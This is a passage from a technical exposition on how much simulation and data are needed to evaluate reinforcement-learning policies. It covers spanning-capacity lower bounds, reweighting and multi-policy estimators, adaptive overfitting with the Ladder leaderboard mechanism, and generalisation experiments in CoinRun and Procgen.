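These bounds also hold in the coin-toss problem of Theorem 2. Any fixed P gives the actions that look perfect on m scenarios a total weight of 2^−m on average, so choosing one of them usually means a divergence of at least about m·ln 2. The formula then gives a margin of at least 0.59 of the range of returns. When returns run from −1 to 1, that is at least 1.18, which covers the error of 1. The estimate for the lucky policy is as wrong as before, but the margin is now wide enough to show that the estimate is uninformative.

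In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks with Many More Parameters than Training Data* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy showed that such calculations can give meaningful bounds for neural networks. They trained one network with about 471,000 parameters on 55,000 examples to sort handwritten digits into two groups. For the randomised version of this network, the bound on the error was 16%, and the measured error on new digits was 3.4%.

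Anirudha Majumdar, Alec Farid and Anoopkumar Sonar applied the method to policies in *PAC-Bayes Control* (2021). They treat each training environment, such as an arrangement of obstacles, as one independent example, and train a distribution over policies to minimise the resulting bound on cost in new environments. Each environment corresponds to a scenario, and a whole episode yields a single bounded number, so the proof requires neither smooth dynamics nor a finite set of actions. They used the method for obstacle avoidance, grasping with neural networks and controlling a small drone.

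One long stream of experience doesn't provide independent examples. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) addresses this by including the mixing time in its bound, so slowly mixing environments get wider margins, and also uses the bound to guide training. With a simulator, the evaluator can avoid these wider margins by drawing independent scenarios, and can then certify a single finished policy more easily with about 740 fresh ones. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds are more useful when fresh scenarios are scarce, or when the evaluator needs to know during the search which high estimates to trust.

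## How much simulation is unavoidable?

A complete trajectory tree for 20 steps and two actions takes about two million simulator calls. Pruning cuts this to 420 for a class in which each policy departs from a default action in a single state. For other classes, however, Jia and colleagues prove that no method can keep the number of calls from growing exponentially with the horizon. These classes differ in their spanning capacity C(Π), the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in a class Π can together reach at any one step of a deterministic environment.

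### What a class can reach

Suppose the shop owner considers only two policies, always discounting and always charging full price. Each policy visits one state-action pair per day, so the capacity is at most 2. It is exactly 2 because the policies take different actions in the same state on the first day. A pruned tree for this class needs at most 2H calls, or 40 for a horizon of 20.

Now suppose the class contains every sequence of prices fixed in advance. With two prices, there are 2^H sequences. If every sequence of choices leads to a different state, each policy visits its own state-action pair on the last day, so the capacity is 2^H.

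The VC dimension doesn't reflect this difference. The fixed sequences have VC dimension H, which is small enough for a polynomial number of trees. Rules that discount whenever the number of passers-by reaches some cut-off are even simpler, with VC dimension 1, but they have the same capacity because an environment can separate them by repeated halving. Suppose the cut-offs are the whole numbers from 1 to 8. On the first day 4 people pass, so owners with cut-offs from 1 to 4 discount and the others charge full price. On the second day 2 people pass if the owner discounted and 6 if she did not, which splits each group in half. After a similar third day, the eight cut-offs have led to eight different state-action pairs. If the observed quantity and the cut-off can be any real numbers, the splitting can continue for any number of days. Linear rules on several features include such cut-offs, so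 their capacity is also 2^H.

| Policy class (two actions) | VC dimension | Spanning capacity at H = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Two constant policies | 1 | 2 |
| Default action except in one state | 1 | 21 |
| Default action except in at most two states | 2 | 211 |
| Cut-off on one real-valued observation | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| All fixed action sequences | 20 | 1,048,576 |

### Upper and lower bounds

With a generative model and returns between 0 and 1, Jia and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to find a policy within ε of the best in a finite class is at most of order

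H·C(Π)·log(|Π|/δ)/ε²,

where |Π| is the number of policies. This is the number of trees in the finite-class bound multiplied by the largest possible size of a pruned tree. They also show that every method needs at least on the order of

C(Π)·log(1/δ)/ε²

samples in some environment.

The lower bound comes from an environment where, at one step, the policy class can reach C(Π) different state-action pairs. Each pair gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one whose probability is higher by ε. Detecting this difference takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, and samples from one pair give no information about the others, so the evaluator needs that many from each of the C(Π) pairs. Knowing every transition in advance doesn't help, because only the rewards are unknown.

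For the class of all fixed sequences of 20 actions, with ε = δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound requires about 3,510 trees, or 7.4 billion calls. The lower bound is about 420 million calls, leaving out constants and the factor log(1/δ). The bound proved for trees may be too large by a factor of about H·log|Π|, but the factor of 2^H is unavoidable.

The lower bound is for finding a good policy, but uniform evaluation needs at least as much simulation. If the estimates for every policy in the class are within ε/2 of the true values, the policy with the highest estimate is within ε of the best.

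For infinite classes, the Natarajan dimension N replaces the logarithm of the number of policies. It extends VC dimension to more than two actions. A class shatters a set of states in this sense if there are two labellings that differ on every state, and for every way of choosing between them state by state, some policy makes those choices. The labelling argument for trees works as before, except that a pruned tree has at most H·C(Π) places where a policy chooses an action. Apart from logarithms, the upper bound becomes H·C(Π)·(N + log(1/δ))/ε². (One of the omitted logarithms is that of C(Π), which is of order H when the capacity is exponential. It corresponds to the factor H in the earlier sample size for trees.)

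The lower bound for infinite classes is of order (C(Π) + N/H)·log(1/δ)/ε². It adds the capacity and the dimension, whereas the upper bound multiplies them. Jia and colleagues left open whether this gap can be closed.

An expert could help by revealing, at each visited state, the best return obtainable after each action. If the policy class Π contains the optimal policy, the number of samples needed with this information no longer depends on the class's capacity, C(Π). Otherwise, some environments still require on the order of C(Π) samples.

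### When the evaluator can only start again

The upper bound requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state. With online access, where every episode starts over, a small capacity is not enough.

The counterexample of Jia and colleagues resembles a collection of 2^(2H) combination locks, one of which is drawn at random in each episode. In a fraction ε of the locks, following the best policy to the end gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and departing from it even once lowers the probability to 1/2. In all other locks, the probability is 1/2 under every policy. The agent cannot tell from the states whether it has made a mistake or which kind of lock it faces.

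With a generative model, the evaluator can return to the same lock and try different actions until it finds the pattern of rewards, but online, the next episode almost certainly has a different lock. With H = 20 there are about a trillion locks, and the evaluator would need roughly a million episodes before expecting to see any lock twice.

For each whole number ℓ from 2 to H and each small enough ε, there is a class of about 1/ε^ℓ policies whose capacity is at most of order H^(4ℓ+2). The evaluator needs at least on the order of 1/ε^ℓ episodes for this class, with the lower bound capped at 2^(H/3). Below the cap, this is comparable to the number of policies, so sharing episodes reduces the number needed very little. With ℓ = √H and ε = 2^(−√H), the number of episodes needed grows exponentially in H, while the logarithm of the capacity grows no faster than order √H·log H.

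This example requires random transitions. If transitions are deterministic, repeating the same actions leads back to the same state, so the bounds for a generative model also apply to online access.

Some policy classes remain easy to evaluate online even when transitions are random. One example is the class of policies that depart from the default action in one state, with a horizon of 20 days. An evaluator can choose at random among 21 action sequences, which use either the default action every day or the other action on exactly one day. Every policy in the class always produces one of these sequences, so on average one run in 21 agrees with it. If the evaluator chose each day's action by coin toss, only about one run in a million would agree.

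Jia and colleagues generalise this idea to "sunflower classes". Such a class has a small core of policies, and each policy in the class has a limited number of special states. Any stretch of a policy's behaviour that avoids its special states must be possible under some core policy. The evaluator runs core policies to learn about the common behaviour and collects extra episodes from the special states that policies reach often. If the size of the core, the number of special states and the spanning capacity are all polynomial in H, a polynomial number of online episodes is enough. They leave open whether this condition is necessary.

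### Which resets help in an easy environment?

Spanning capacity describes the worst environment for a policy class, and a particular environment may be much easier. If the only state in the pricing example is whether the competitor ran a promotion yesterday, there are only four state-action pairs, no matter how many price sequences the owner considers.

Coverability measures this for a given environment and policy class. It is the smallest c for which, at each step, some fixed distribution gives every state at least 1/c of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives it. Defining it for state-action pairs instead of states changes it by at most a factor equal to the number of actions. With the state-action definition, Jia and colleagues show that the spanning capacity equals the largest coverability over all environments. They asked whether the amount of simulation needed for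 evaluation could depend on the coverability of the actual environment instead of this maximum.

Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, show that it can't in general. They construct environments with coverability 2 in which finding a policy within 1/8 of the best takes a number of samples exponential in H, even if the evaluator can query the simulator at any state. (The theorem covers deterministic methods that return a policy from the class.)

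The construction is again a combination lock. At each step, the agent is on either a good path or a bad one, and a wrong action moves it to the bad path for the rest of the episode. Only the end of the good path gives a reward. The agent sees a picture drawn at random from a set belonging to its hidden state. After the first step, a good state has about 2^H possible pictures and a bad state about 2^(2H), which for H = 20 is about a million good pictures and a trillion bad ones. An evaluator that picks a picture to start from will almost certainly pick a bad one. It can also return to pictures it has seen, but without a reward it cannot tell which of them are good. Li identifies the same difficulty behind many of these lower bounds, namely that an agent in a very large state space may never see the same state twice.

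One remedy would be to give the evaluator a distribution of starting points that covers the whole environment well. In another construction, Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that this can fail too. They add decoy states, which no policy can reach from the real start and in which the final reward is reversed. An exploratory start is good with probability 1/4, a decoy with probability 1/4 and bad with probability 1/2. From a bad state, the reward is a fair coin toss. The correct action sequence therefore succeeds with probability

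1/4·1 + 1/4·0 + 1/2·1/2 = 1/2.

A sequence that is correct except for its last action fails from the good states and succeeds from the decoys, so it also succeeds half the time. Any other sequence ends in a coin toss. The rewards from exploratory starts therefore carry no information about which sequence is correct.

An evaluator with both the exploratory starts and the ability to return can solve this problem. It can go back to one particular picture at the last step, repeat the same action many times, and use the average reward to tell whether the picture belongs to a good, bad or decoy state. It can then work backwards from the last step to the first.

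Krishnamurthy and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for Block MDPs, environments with few hidden states, no two of which share an observation. The algorithm builds what they call a policy emulator, a small table of states and transitions in which every policy in the class has nearly the same value as in the real environment. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the horizon, the number of hidden states and actions, the logarithm of the number of policies, and a measure of how well the exploratory distribution covers every possible next state.

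| Access | Cost when the environment has good coverage |
|---|---|
| New episodes from the start state only | exponential in the worst case |
| Also returning to visited states | exponential in the worst case |
| Querying any state | exponential in the worst case |
| Exploratory starts | exponential in the worst case, but polynomial if the class is policy complete |
| Exploratory starts and returning to visited states | polynomial in Block MDPs |

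A class is policy complete if, for every policy in it and every step, it also contains a policy that takes the best action at that step, assuming the original policy takes over afterwards. Even this demanding condition doesn't help without exploratory starts, because the example with a million good pictures satisfies it.

### Random draws and simulator calls

The exponential lower bounds apply to the number of simulator calls, so they don't contradict the PEGASUS guarantee, which bounds the number of random draws. In PEGASUS, the evaluator draws all random numbers in advance and needs only a polynomial number of scenarios.

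For the fixed sequences of 20 actions, 3,510 scenarios contain about 70,200 random numbers (if each step uses one), which determine the estimates for all 1,048,576 policies. But each estimate takes 70,200 simulator calls, so computing them all separately takes about 74 billion. Building a complete tree for each scenario takes about a tenth as many, because sequences that begin the same way share the calls for their common part.

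An evaluator that can set the random numbers may be able to reduce the factor 1/ε² in the lower bound. For example, it could estimate the probability of success at one state by trying evenly spaced values of p instead of averaging random draws. But if only one of a million sequences earns a reward, setting p doesn't show which one, and the evaluator has to try about half of them on average to find it.

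A search that tries only 50 policies avoids most of this simulation, but the best of those 50 may be much worse than the best in the class. If the evaluator could read the simulator's code, it might find the hidden reward without running the simulator, but the difficulty would then lie in analysing the code.

### Evaluating a short list

Often the evaluator only needs to estimate the value of each of K given policies, such as networks trained with different settings, rather than search a policy class. In the worst case, testing each policy separately is close to optimal, since K policies can have a spanning capacity of K. Using far fewer episodes requires similarities between the policies or structure in the environment.

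If the policies choose their actions at random, one can reweight complete runs. Suppose policy μ produced a run and the evaluator wants to estimate the value of policy π. It multiplies the run's return by

(probability of the run under π)/(probability of the run under μ).

Each of these probabilities is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition, observation and reward probabilities. *Learning from Scarce Experience* explains that the environment's part is the same in both, so it cancels in their ratio. The evaluator therefore needs only the two policies' action probabilities, which it knows, to weight the returns. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate.

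If μ discounts with probability 0.5 each day and π with probability 0.9, each discount in the record multiplies the weight by 1.8 and each full price multiplies it by 0.2. Most runs get tiny weights, and a few get very large ones. The average squared weight, which measures how unreliable this makes the estimate, grows by a factor of 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 1.64 per day, reaching about 140 after ten days and 20,000 after twenty. For a policy that discounts with probability 0.6, which is much closer to μ, the factor is 1.04 per day, so the average squared weight is only about 2.2 after twenty days.

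Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs usually reduces the variance but introduces bias. One can also collect the runs from several policies and use the average of their probabilities as each weight's denominator. If each of the K listed policies supplies an equal share of the runs, the denominator is at least 1/K of the numerator, so no weight exceeds K. Each policy's estimate then has an average squared weight of at most K, and of exactly 1 if all the policies are identical. The number of runs needed therefore depends on how similar the policies' complete runs are.

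*Learning from Scarce Experience* tests reweighting on a simulated cart that carries loads from one end of a line to the other in trials of 100 steps. The cart can sense its position but not whether it is loaded. Policies without memory improved fastest but levelled off at a poor return, while policies with at least one bit of memory could reach the optimal return of 13. Reweighting, which reuses all earlier runs, also learned faster than REINFORCE, a standard gradient method that discards each run after one update.

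The paper's theoretical bound does not explain this success. When there are two actions and the data come from choosing between them by coin toss, the required number of runs contains the factor (2(1 − c))^(4H), where H is the horizon and c is the smallest probability that a policy may assign to an action. With c = 0.1 and H = 100, this factor is about 10^102. The paper calls the dependence on the horizon weak, but the factor grows exponentially with H. The experiment avoided the worst case by taking about half of its runs from the best policy found so far, which probably kept the weights for similar policies moderate.

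A search can also go wrong because of how it chooses which policies to run. In one of the paper's examples, an action loses 10 in 99% of trials and gains 1,090 in the other 1%, for an average of 1, while the alternative always yields 0. A search that mostly ran the policy that looked best did much worse than one that chose policies at random, because it tended to abandon the better action before the rare gain occurred.

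### Sharing parts of a run

Reweighting uses the probability of a complete run, even if two policies differ at only one point. Chris Dann, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and Teodor Marinov proposed a method that needs less simulation in *Multiple-Policy High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (2023). If several policies take the same action in a state, the evaluator uses one simulated result for all of them, then builds a run for each policy from the shared results.

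Chen, Pacchiano and Paschalidis (2024), in *Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation*, give the cost of this method for rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Apart from logarithms, it is

(H²/ε²)·E[Σ 1/d_max(s)] + S·H²·K/ε,

where S is the number of states and d_max(s) is the highest probability with which any listed policy reaches state s. The sum runs over the state-action pairs that occur in the policies' synthesised runs. Policies that often agree produce fewer distinct pairs, so the sum is smaller.

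The amount of simulation can still grow with K when the policies differ only in ways that don't affect their values. Suppose K policies choose different actions on the first day and behave identically afterwards, and each first action leads to the same rare state with small probability p. The chance that at least one of the K runs reaches this state is about Kp, and the state then adds 1/p to the sum, so on average it adds Kp·(1/p) = K. But since the policies all have the same value, testing one would have been enough.

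Chen and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called CAESAR, which weights visits to states instead of complete runs. The weight for a state-action pair on a given day is the probability that the policy visits it divided by the probability that the data contain it, so the weight doesn't depend on how the agent reached that state.

This can make a very large difference, as in the pricing example when the evaluator can see whether the competitor ran a promotion yesterday. Only one in a million 20-day coin-toss runs agrees with a policy of always discounting. But after the first few days, the competitor has run a promotion the day before on about 75% of days under that policy and 53% under coin-toss pricing. The weight for a discount is then about 0.75/(0.53·0.5) = 2.8 after a promotion and 0.25/(0.47·0.5) = 1.1 otherwise. The average squared weight is 2.4 for a late day, compared with 2^20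 for the complete run.

These visiting probabilities are unknown, so CAESAR begins by estimating them to within a constant factor. This takes a number of runs proportional to only 1/ε. It then chooses a mixture of policies to run, such that the worst average squared weight on the list is as small as possible. Finally it estimates the weights more precisely, one step at a time, and uses them to calculate all K values from the same data. The total number of runs is, apart from logarithms and smaller terms,

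(H⁴/ε²)·Σ_h max_k Σ_(s,a) d_k(s,a)²/μ*(s,a),

where d_k is the probability that policy k visits the pair at step h, and μ* is the same probability under the chosen mixture. The inner sum is the average squared weight. It equals 1 if all the policies are identical, and the whole expression is never more than H⁵·S·A/ε², where A is the number of actions.

So the amount of simulation needed depends on how much the policies' visits overlap, and K enters only through logarithms and lower-order terms. But the amount grows quickly with H. For identical policies, the formula gives H⁵/ε², while testing each one separately takes on the order of K·H²/ε². If we ignore constants, CAESAR's guarantee at a horizon of 20 is better only for more than 8,000 policies. The researchers attribute the factor H⁴ to errors that accumulate as the algorithm estimates weights step by step, and conjecture that H² is possible.

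### Choosing informative runs

Sometimes a policy can be evaluated in fewer trials by running a different one. Suppose the owner's full-price days always earn 0, while a discount earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. A policy that discounts with probability 0.1 then earns 1 on 5% of days, and its daily reward has a variance of 0.0475. If the evaluator always discounts and multiplies the result by 0.1, the estimate is unbiased and its variance is only 0.0025, so it needs 19 times fewer trials for the same precision. Multiplying the same results by 0.2 evaluates a policy that discounts with probability 0.2, with one-ninth the variance of running that policy.

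This works because the evaluator already knows that full-price days earn nothing. In *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Shuze Liu and colleagues develop the idea by designing a single behaviour policy to reduce the variance for all the listed policies. They prove that, under certain conditions, it gives better estimates for every policy than separate testing does, with many times fewer samples. The number of samples needed depends on how well one set of actions suits all the policies and on how good the information used in the design is.

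Policies that take different actions can still share trials if their rewards have a linear structure. In a linear bandit, a one-step problem, the expected reward of each option is a sum of d known features multiplied by unknown weights, so every trial gives information about the same d weights. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that one can distribute N trials among the options so that, apart from rounding, no estimate has a variance above d/N times that of a single trial. If a list of 1,000 policies has this structure with d = 5 and rewards between 0 and 1, about 10,600 trials are enough for ε = δ = 0.05, while testing each policy separately takes about 2.1 million. If the rewards are not exactly linear in the features, some error will remain no matter how many trials the evaluator runs.

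### Few states, every policy

When the environment has few states, the evaluator can cover every policy with a feasible number of simulator calls, because all policies depend on the same small table of transitions and rewards. With 50 states, two actions and 20 steps, there are 2^1000 deterministic policies that choose an action based on the current state and step. The finite-class bound requires about 139,000 independent samples of the environment. If each sample is a world in the sense of Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues, with one draw for every combination of state, action and step, it requires 2,000 calls. That makes about 280 million calls in total, compared with 290 billion for complete trees. For S states and A actions, the number of calls grows roughly as S²·A·H²·log A/ε², so the horizon H no longer appears in an exponent.

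The same approach works with recorded episodes if they cover the relevant state-action pairs. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Ming Yin, Yu Bai and Yu-Xiang Wang, studies how accurately one can evaluate all policies at once from such data. An important quantity is d_m, the data-collecting policy's smallest probability of visiting any state-action pair it can reach. If a relevant pair occurs in only one episode in 10,000, most of the data provide no information about it.

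Yin and Wang then showed in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the number of states matters more for some sets of policies than for others. When transitions don't change from day to day and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, methods that estimate the transition table need at least on the order of H²·S/(d_m·ε²) episodes to evaluate every policy. For policies that are nearly optimal in the estimated table, H²/(d_m·ε²) episodes are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 50 states, a horizon of 20, d_m = 0.01 and an error of 5% of the range of returns, these formulas give 2 million and 40,000 episodes. Both assume that the data cover every state-action pair the policies might visit. If the shop has never offered a discount, even many days of records can't show what a discount would earn.

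## Do the guarantees hold when policies are trained and redesigned on the same episodes?

A uniform guarantee covers every policy in the class, including the one that training finds. Training on the evaluation episodes is therefore legitimate if the evaluator fixed the policy class before drawing the episodes and drew enough of them for a class of that size. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) makes the same point about data analysis in general.

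For a controller with ten 32-bit parameters, the finite-class bound requires about 45,000 scenarios at ε = δ = 0.05. A programmer can run gradient ascent on those scenarios for as long as she likes, restart it and keep the best result. The final training score is within 0.05 of the true value with 95% probability, even without a separate test set. This holds only if the class includes everything she might adjust. If she also intends to choose among eight sets of input features, the class is eight times as large, which adds about 420 scenarios.

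This guarantee applies when the policy is scored by its average return over the whole batch. Some training methods instead reweight runs of earlier policies, which can introduce bias. Suppose a shop owner earns 0 on a full-price day, and 1 or 0 with equal probability on a discount day. She discounts with probability 0.5 on the first day. She then raises that probability to 0.9 if she discounted and earned 1, lowers it to 0.1 if she discounted and earned 0, and keeps it at 0.5 if she charged full price. Reweighting the first day's result to evaluate her new policy gives 0.45 on average, but the new policy's average value is 0.25. The estimate is too high because a lucky discount raises the probability of discounting and is then given a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

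Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence*, show that gradient estimates can be biased in the same way. They control the error with a covering argument, which approximates the possible policies with a finite set. Under their assumptions, a method that reuses all past runs needs on the order of 1/ε runs, instead of 1/ε², to bring the squared length of the gradient below ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

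### Policies that memorise levels

In a hypothetical game with a practically unlimited supply of levels, each level has its own background picture and two doors, one of which hides a prize. The player chooses one door. The game's designers toss a coin to place the prize in each level, so the picture is unrelated to the prize's location. A policy can still memorize the winning door for each picture it sees in training. After training on 500 levels, it wins on 100% of them and on 50% of new ones.

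No number of training levels prevents this, because the class of all such tables shatters every set of levels. A game with N levels would have 2^N tables, and the finite-class bound would require about 139·N training levels for an error of 0.05, more than the game has.

Limiting the size of the table keeps memorised answers from raising the training score much. If the table can hold 100 pictures and there are 10,000 training levels, the increase is only about half a percentage point.

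Trained agents do memorise in this way. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested this by multiplying some of the rewards by random numbers between −1 and 1. It reports that agents in a simulated throwing task memorised the training set perfectly but did poorly on the test set. In another experiment, the model lacked the capacity to memorise the random rewards of even 100 training seeds, and it learned the true reward as long as some rewards were not randomised.

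*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports a similar result for a game based on *Zelda*. Policies trained on a single level scored close to the maximum on that level, but often did worse than random play on others. Policies trained on four levels scored high on all four, but only slightly better on other levels than policies trained on one.

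### Redesigning after seeing the scores

Designers seldom commit to one class. They try a network, look at its scores, add a feature or rewrite a prompt, and try again. The final class may be small, but which one they end up with depends on the episodes.

To apply a uniform bound, we have to count every policy class the designers could have ended up with. Suppose a designer watches a replay of a failure in the two-door game and adds the rule "if the picture shows a red barn, choose the left door". She ends up with a single policy, but she would have written a different rule after seeing a different batch of levels. If she can add any number of such rules, the possible results include every lookup table from pictures to doors.

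The count stays manageable if she learns little from each test. Suppose she redesigns the ten-parameter controller 50 times and learns only whether each version improved on the best so far, without seeing the episodes or the trained parameters. She can then receive at most 2^50 different sequences of answers, each leading to one class of 2^320 controllers. The finite-class bound for all these classes together requires about 52,000 scenarios, compared with 45,000 for a class fixed in advance. If she sees every score to the nearest percentage point, the bound requires about 91,000.

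### Raising a score by majority vote

Seeing only the scores can be enough to produce a large overestimate of performance. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on machine learning competitions where participants submit predicted labels and see how many are correct.

In the two-door game, the attack begins with k policies that assign a random door to each picture. The evaluator scores them all on the same m levels. The attacker discards every policy that scored below one half and combines the rest by majority vote on each level. The combined policy still wins on half of all new levels, because its members' choices on those levels are random.

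On the m scored levels, a random policy's success rate has a standard deviation of 1/(2√m). The policies that scored above one half were therefore right on an average fraction of about 1/2 + 0.4/√m of the levels. This tiny advantage accumulates when many of them vote, just as a slightly biased coin becomes easy to detect after many tosses. For k much smaller than m, the majority's expected score is about

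1/2 + 0.23·√(k/m).

The following table gives the expected scores on 4,000 levels:

| Random policies | Best single policy | Majority vote | True value of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% | 50% |

The uniform bound still holds if we apply it to a class that includes every policy we could have ended up with. For k = 1,000 policies named in advance, m = 4,000 levels and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.036, which covers the best single policy but not the majority vote. The class of majority votes has up to 2^1000 members, one for each subset of the 1,000 policies. Its margin is 0.295, which covers the vote's error of 0.111. Both this margin and the vote's error grow as √(k/m), so a better proof could reduce the constant but not the dependence on k.

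Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 4,000 random labels, with scores rounded to five decimal places as on the competition site Kaggle. The final submission's leaderboard score greatly overstated its accuracy, which was no better than guessing on 8,000 other labels.

Dwork and colleagues give a similar example in which an analyst builds a linear model by asking only whether each of d features has a positive or negative average in the sample. She then gives every feature a weight of the same size, with the same sign as its average. If the features are independent noise with mean zero and variance 1, the model's apparent value averages √(2d/(πn)) on n samples, although its true value is zero. With 100 features and 1,000 samples, that is about 0.25. She could have written down all her questions about the features in advance, and only the final model depends on the answers.

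### Adding noise to the answers

Dwork and colleagues studied how many questions an evaluator can answer accurately from one sample when each question may depend on earlier answers. The questions are statistical queries, which are requests for the average of a function with values between 0 and 1. A policy's value is such an average over scenarios.

The main tool here is differential privacy, a condition developed to protect people whose records are in a database. An algorithm satisfies it if changing any one record hardly changes the probability of any output. The condition still holds after any further processing of the output, so it also covers whatever a designer does with the scores. If a new policy depends on the episodes only through differentially private scores, no single episode can have much influence on it. Dwork and colleagues prove that the policy's average on the batch is then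 close to its true value with high probability.

One way to do this is to add independent random noise to each score. In the attack with 1,000 policies and 4,000 levels, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03. Random policies' scores vary by only about 0.008, so the attacker can barely tell which of them were lucky. The majority's expected score falls from 61.1% to about 52.9%, and she would need about 15 times as many policies to get back to 61.1%.

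Ignoring constants, the number of samples for k queries with error τ is as follows:

| Method | Samples | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averages, queries fixed in advance | log k/τ² | no adaptive choice |
| Plain averages, adaptive queries | at least about k/τ² in the worst case | |
| New samples for every query | k·log k/τ² | |
| Independent noise | √k·(log k)^(3/2)/τ^(5/2) | |
| Private algorithm using all possible data points | log k·log\|X\|/τ⁴ | running time proportional to \|X\| |
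| Checks for overfitting | r·log k/τ² | at most r rounds of adaptive choice |

Here |X| is the number of possible data points. A scenario of twenty 32-bit numbers can take 2^640 values, so no computer could run the algorithm in the fifth row. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can answer many more than n² adaptive queries from n samples. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) later lowered the sample sizes known to be sufficient and extended the results to a much larger family of statistics.

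In the method in the last row, the evaluator divides the sample into r working sets and one checking set. She answers from the first working set while its averages roughly agree with those of the checking set. When they disagree, she answers from the checking set and moves on to the next working set. She therefore uses up a working set only when overfitting occurs.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder mechanism for the narrower purpose of tracking the best result so far, which is mainly what competition organisers need to know. The organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by at least a fixed step η, and rounds it to a multiple of η. Otherwise the participant sees the old best score again.

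If scores lie between 0 and 1, the published score can improve only about 1/η times. The whole record of answers is then determined by when each improvement occurred and what score was published, which leaves far fewer possibilities than a separate score for every submission. Blum and Hardt apply Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to every policy that could follow from such a record. After t submissions to a leaderboard based on n episodes, the probability that the published score misses the true best value by more than ε + η is at most

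exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2)·ln(4t/η) + 1).

The Ladder's guarantee requires about 410,000 episodes for 10,000 submissions and 540,000 for a million, given a total error of 0.05 (η = 0.017, ε = 0.033) and a failure probability of 0.05. If all 10,000 policies had been fixed in advance, 2,580 episodes would be enough. The Ladder's error shrinks with the cube root of n, and Blum and Hardt leave open whether the square-root rate of their lower bound is achievable.

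The mechanism stops the majority-vote attack because few random policies beat the best score so far. Even without a minimum step, only about ten in a sequence of 10,000 would, and ten votes carry little information. When Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets the step automatically, the attack raised the score no more than expected from picking the best of k random submissions.

Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition on judging the quality of photographs. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard, since there had been little overfitting to prevent. Dwork and colleagues say significant overfitting is frequent in Kaggle competitions, but a later meta-analysis of more than a hundred competitions, by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019), found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that people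 who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder themselves.

The guarantee also depends on how many accounts each participant has. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that with M accounts, the Ladder needs on the order of M/ε³ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. A designer who needs an accurate score for every version, including the failed ones, needs a different method.

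### Game agents trained on a limited set of levels

In the late 2010s, several groups measured how many levels an agent must train on before it does equally well on new ones. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game built for this purpose. The player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the far end. A random seed determines each level completely, so the researchers could make as many as they wanted.

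The researchers trained eight agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth on a new level in every episode. They trained each agent for 256 million steps and repeated the experiment five times. Overfitting was substantial below 4,000 training levels and still noticeable at 16,000. The ninth agent did best on new levels.

The ninth agent played about two million levels. An agent with 500 training levels must have played each one thousands of times in the same amount of training. In a uniform bound, m is the number of independently drawn levels, not the number of episodes, so replaying a level does not increase it.

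Standard remedies from supervised learning, such as penalising large weights, reduced overfitting. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones helped more. A larger network also did better on new levels at every training set size, although it can in principle memorise more.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 games. Agents trained for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. They overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. This is far fewer than the billions of episodes that the finite-class bound requires for a network with a million parameters.

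Once the training set was large enough, training scores in many of the games rose as the researchers added levels. A lookup table's score would fall, since a larger set is harder to memorise. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the improvement to the mix of easy and hard levels, which works as a natural curriculum.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where completing one level led to the next. In most games, the agents learned to play the first several levels well. But when they put the levels in random order, test scores showed that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general. The fixed-order setup resembles the Atari games that researchers had long used as a standard test, in which agents also keep meeting nearly identical situations.

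Wang and colleagues studied a simpler environment in which all the random numbers are drawn in advance, as in PEGASUS. The next state was a weighted sum of the current state, the action and random noise. They trained neural networks on 128 episodes of 128 steps and tested them on 128 others. The gap between training and test rewards, averaged over 100 trials, varied with the size of the policy:

| Parameters | Gap |
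|---|---|
| 65,600 | 0.204 |
| 131,300 | 0.183 |
| 263,200 | 0.214 |
| 583,400 | 0.336 |
| 1.1 million | 0.418 |

All else equal, their bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters. It would be about four times as large for the largest network as for the smallest, whereas the measured gap doubled. They also varied how sharply the policy's actions responded to changes in the state. The gap was 0.554 for the sharpest policies and 0.471 for the smoothest, which is consistent with how their bound depends on Lipschitz constants. A larger network can widen the gap and still improve the test score if the training score rises by more than the gap does, so the effect of size need not conflict with CoinRun, where larger networks did better.

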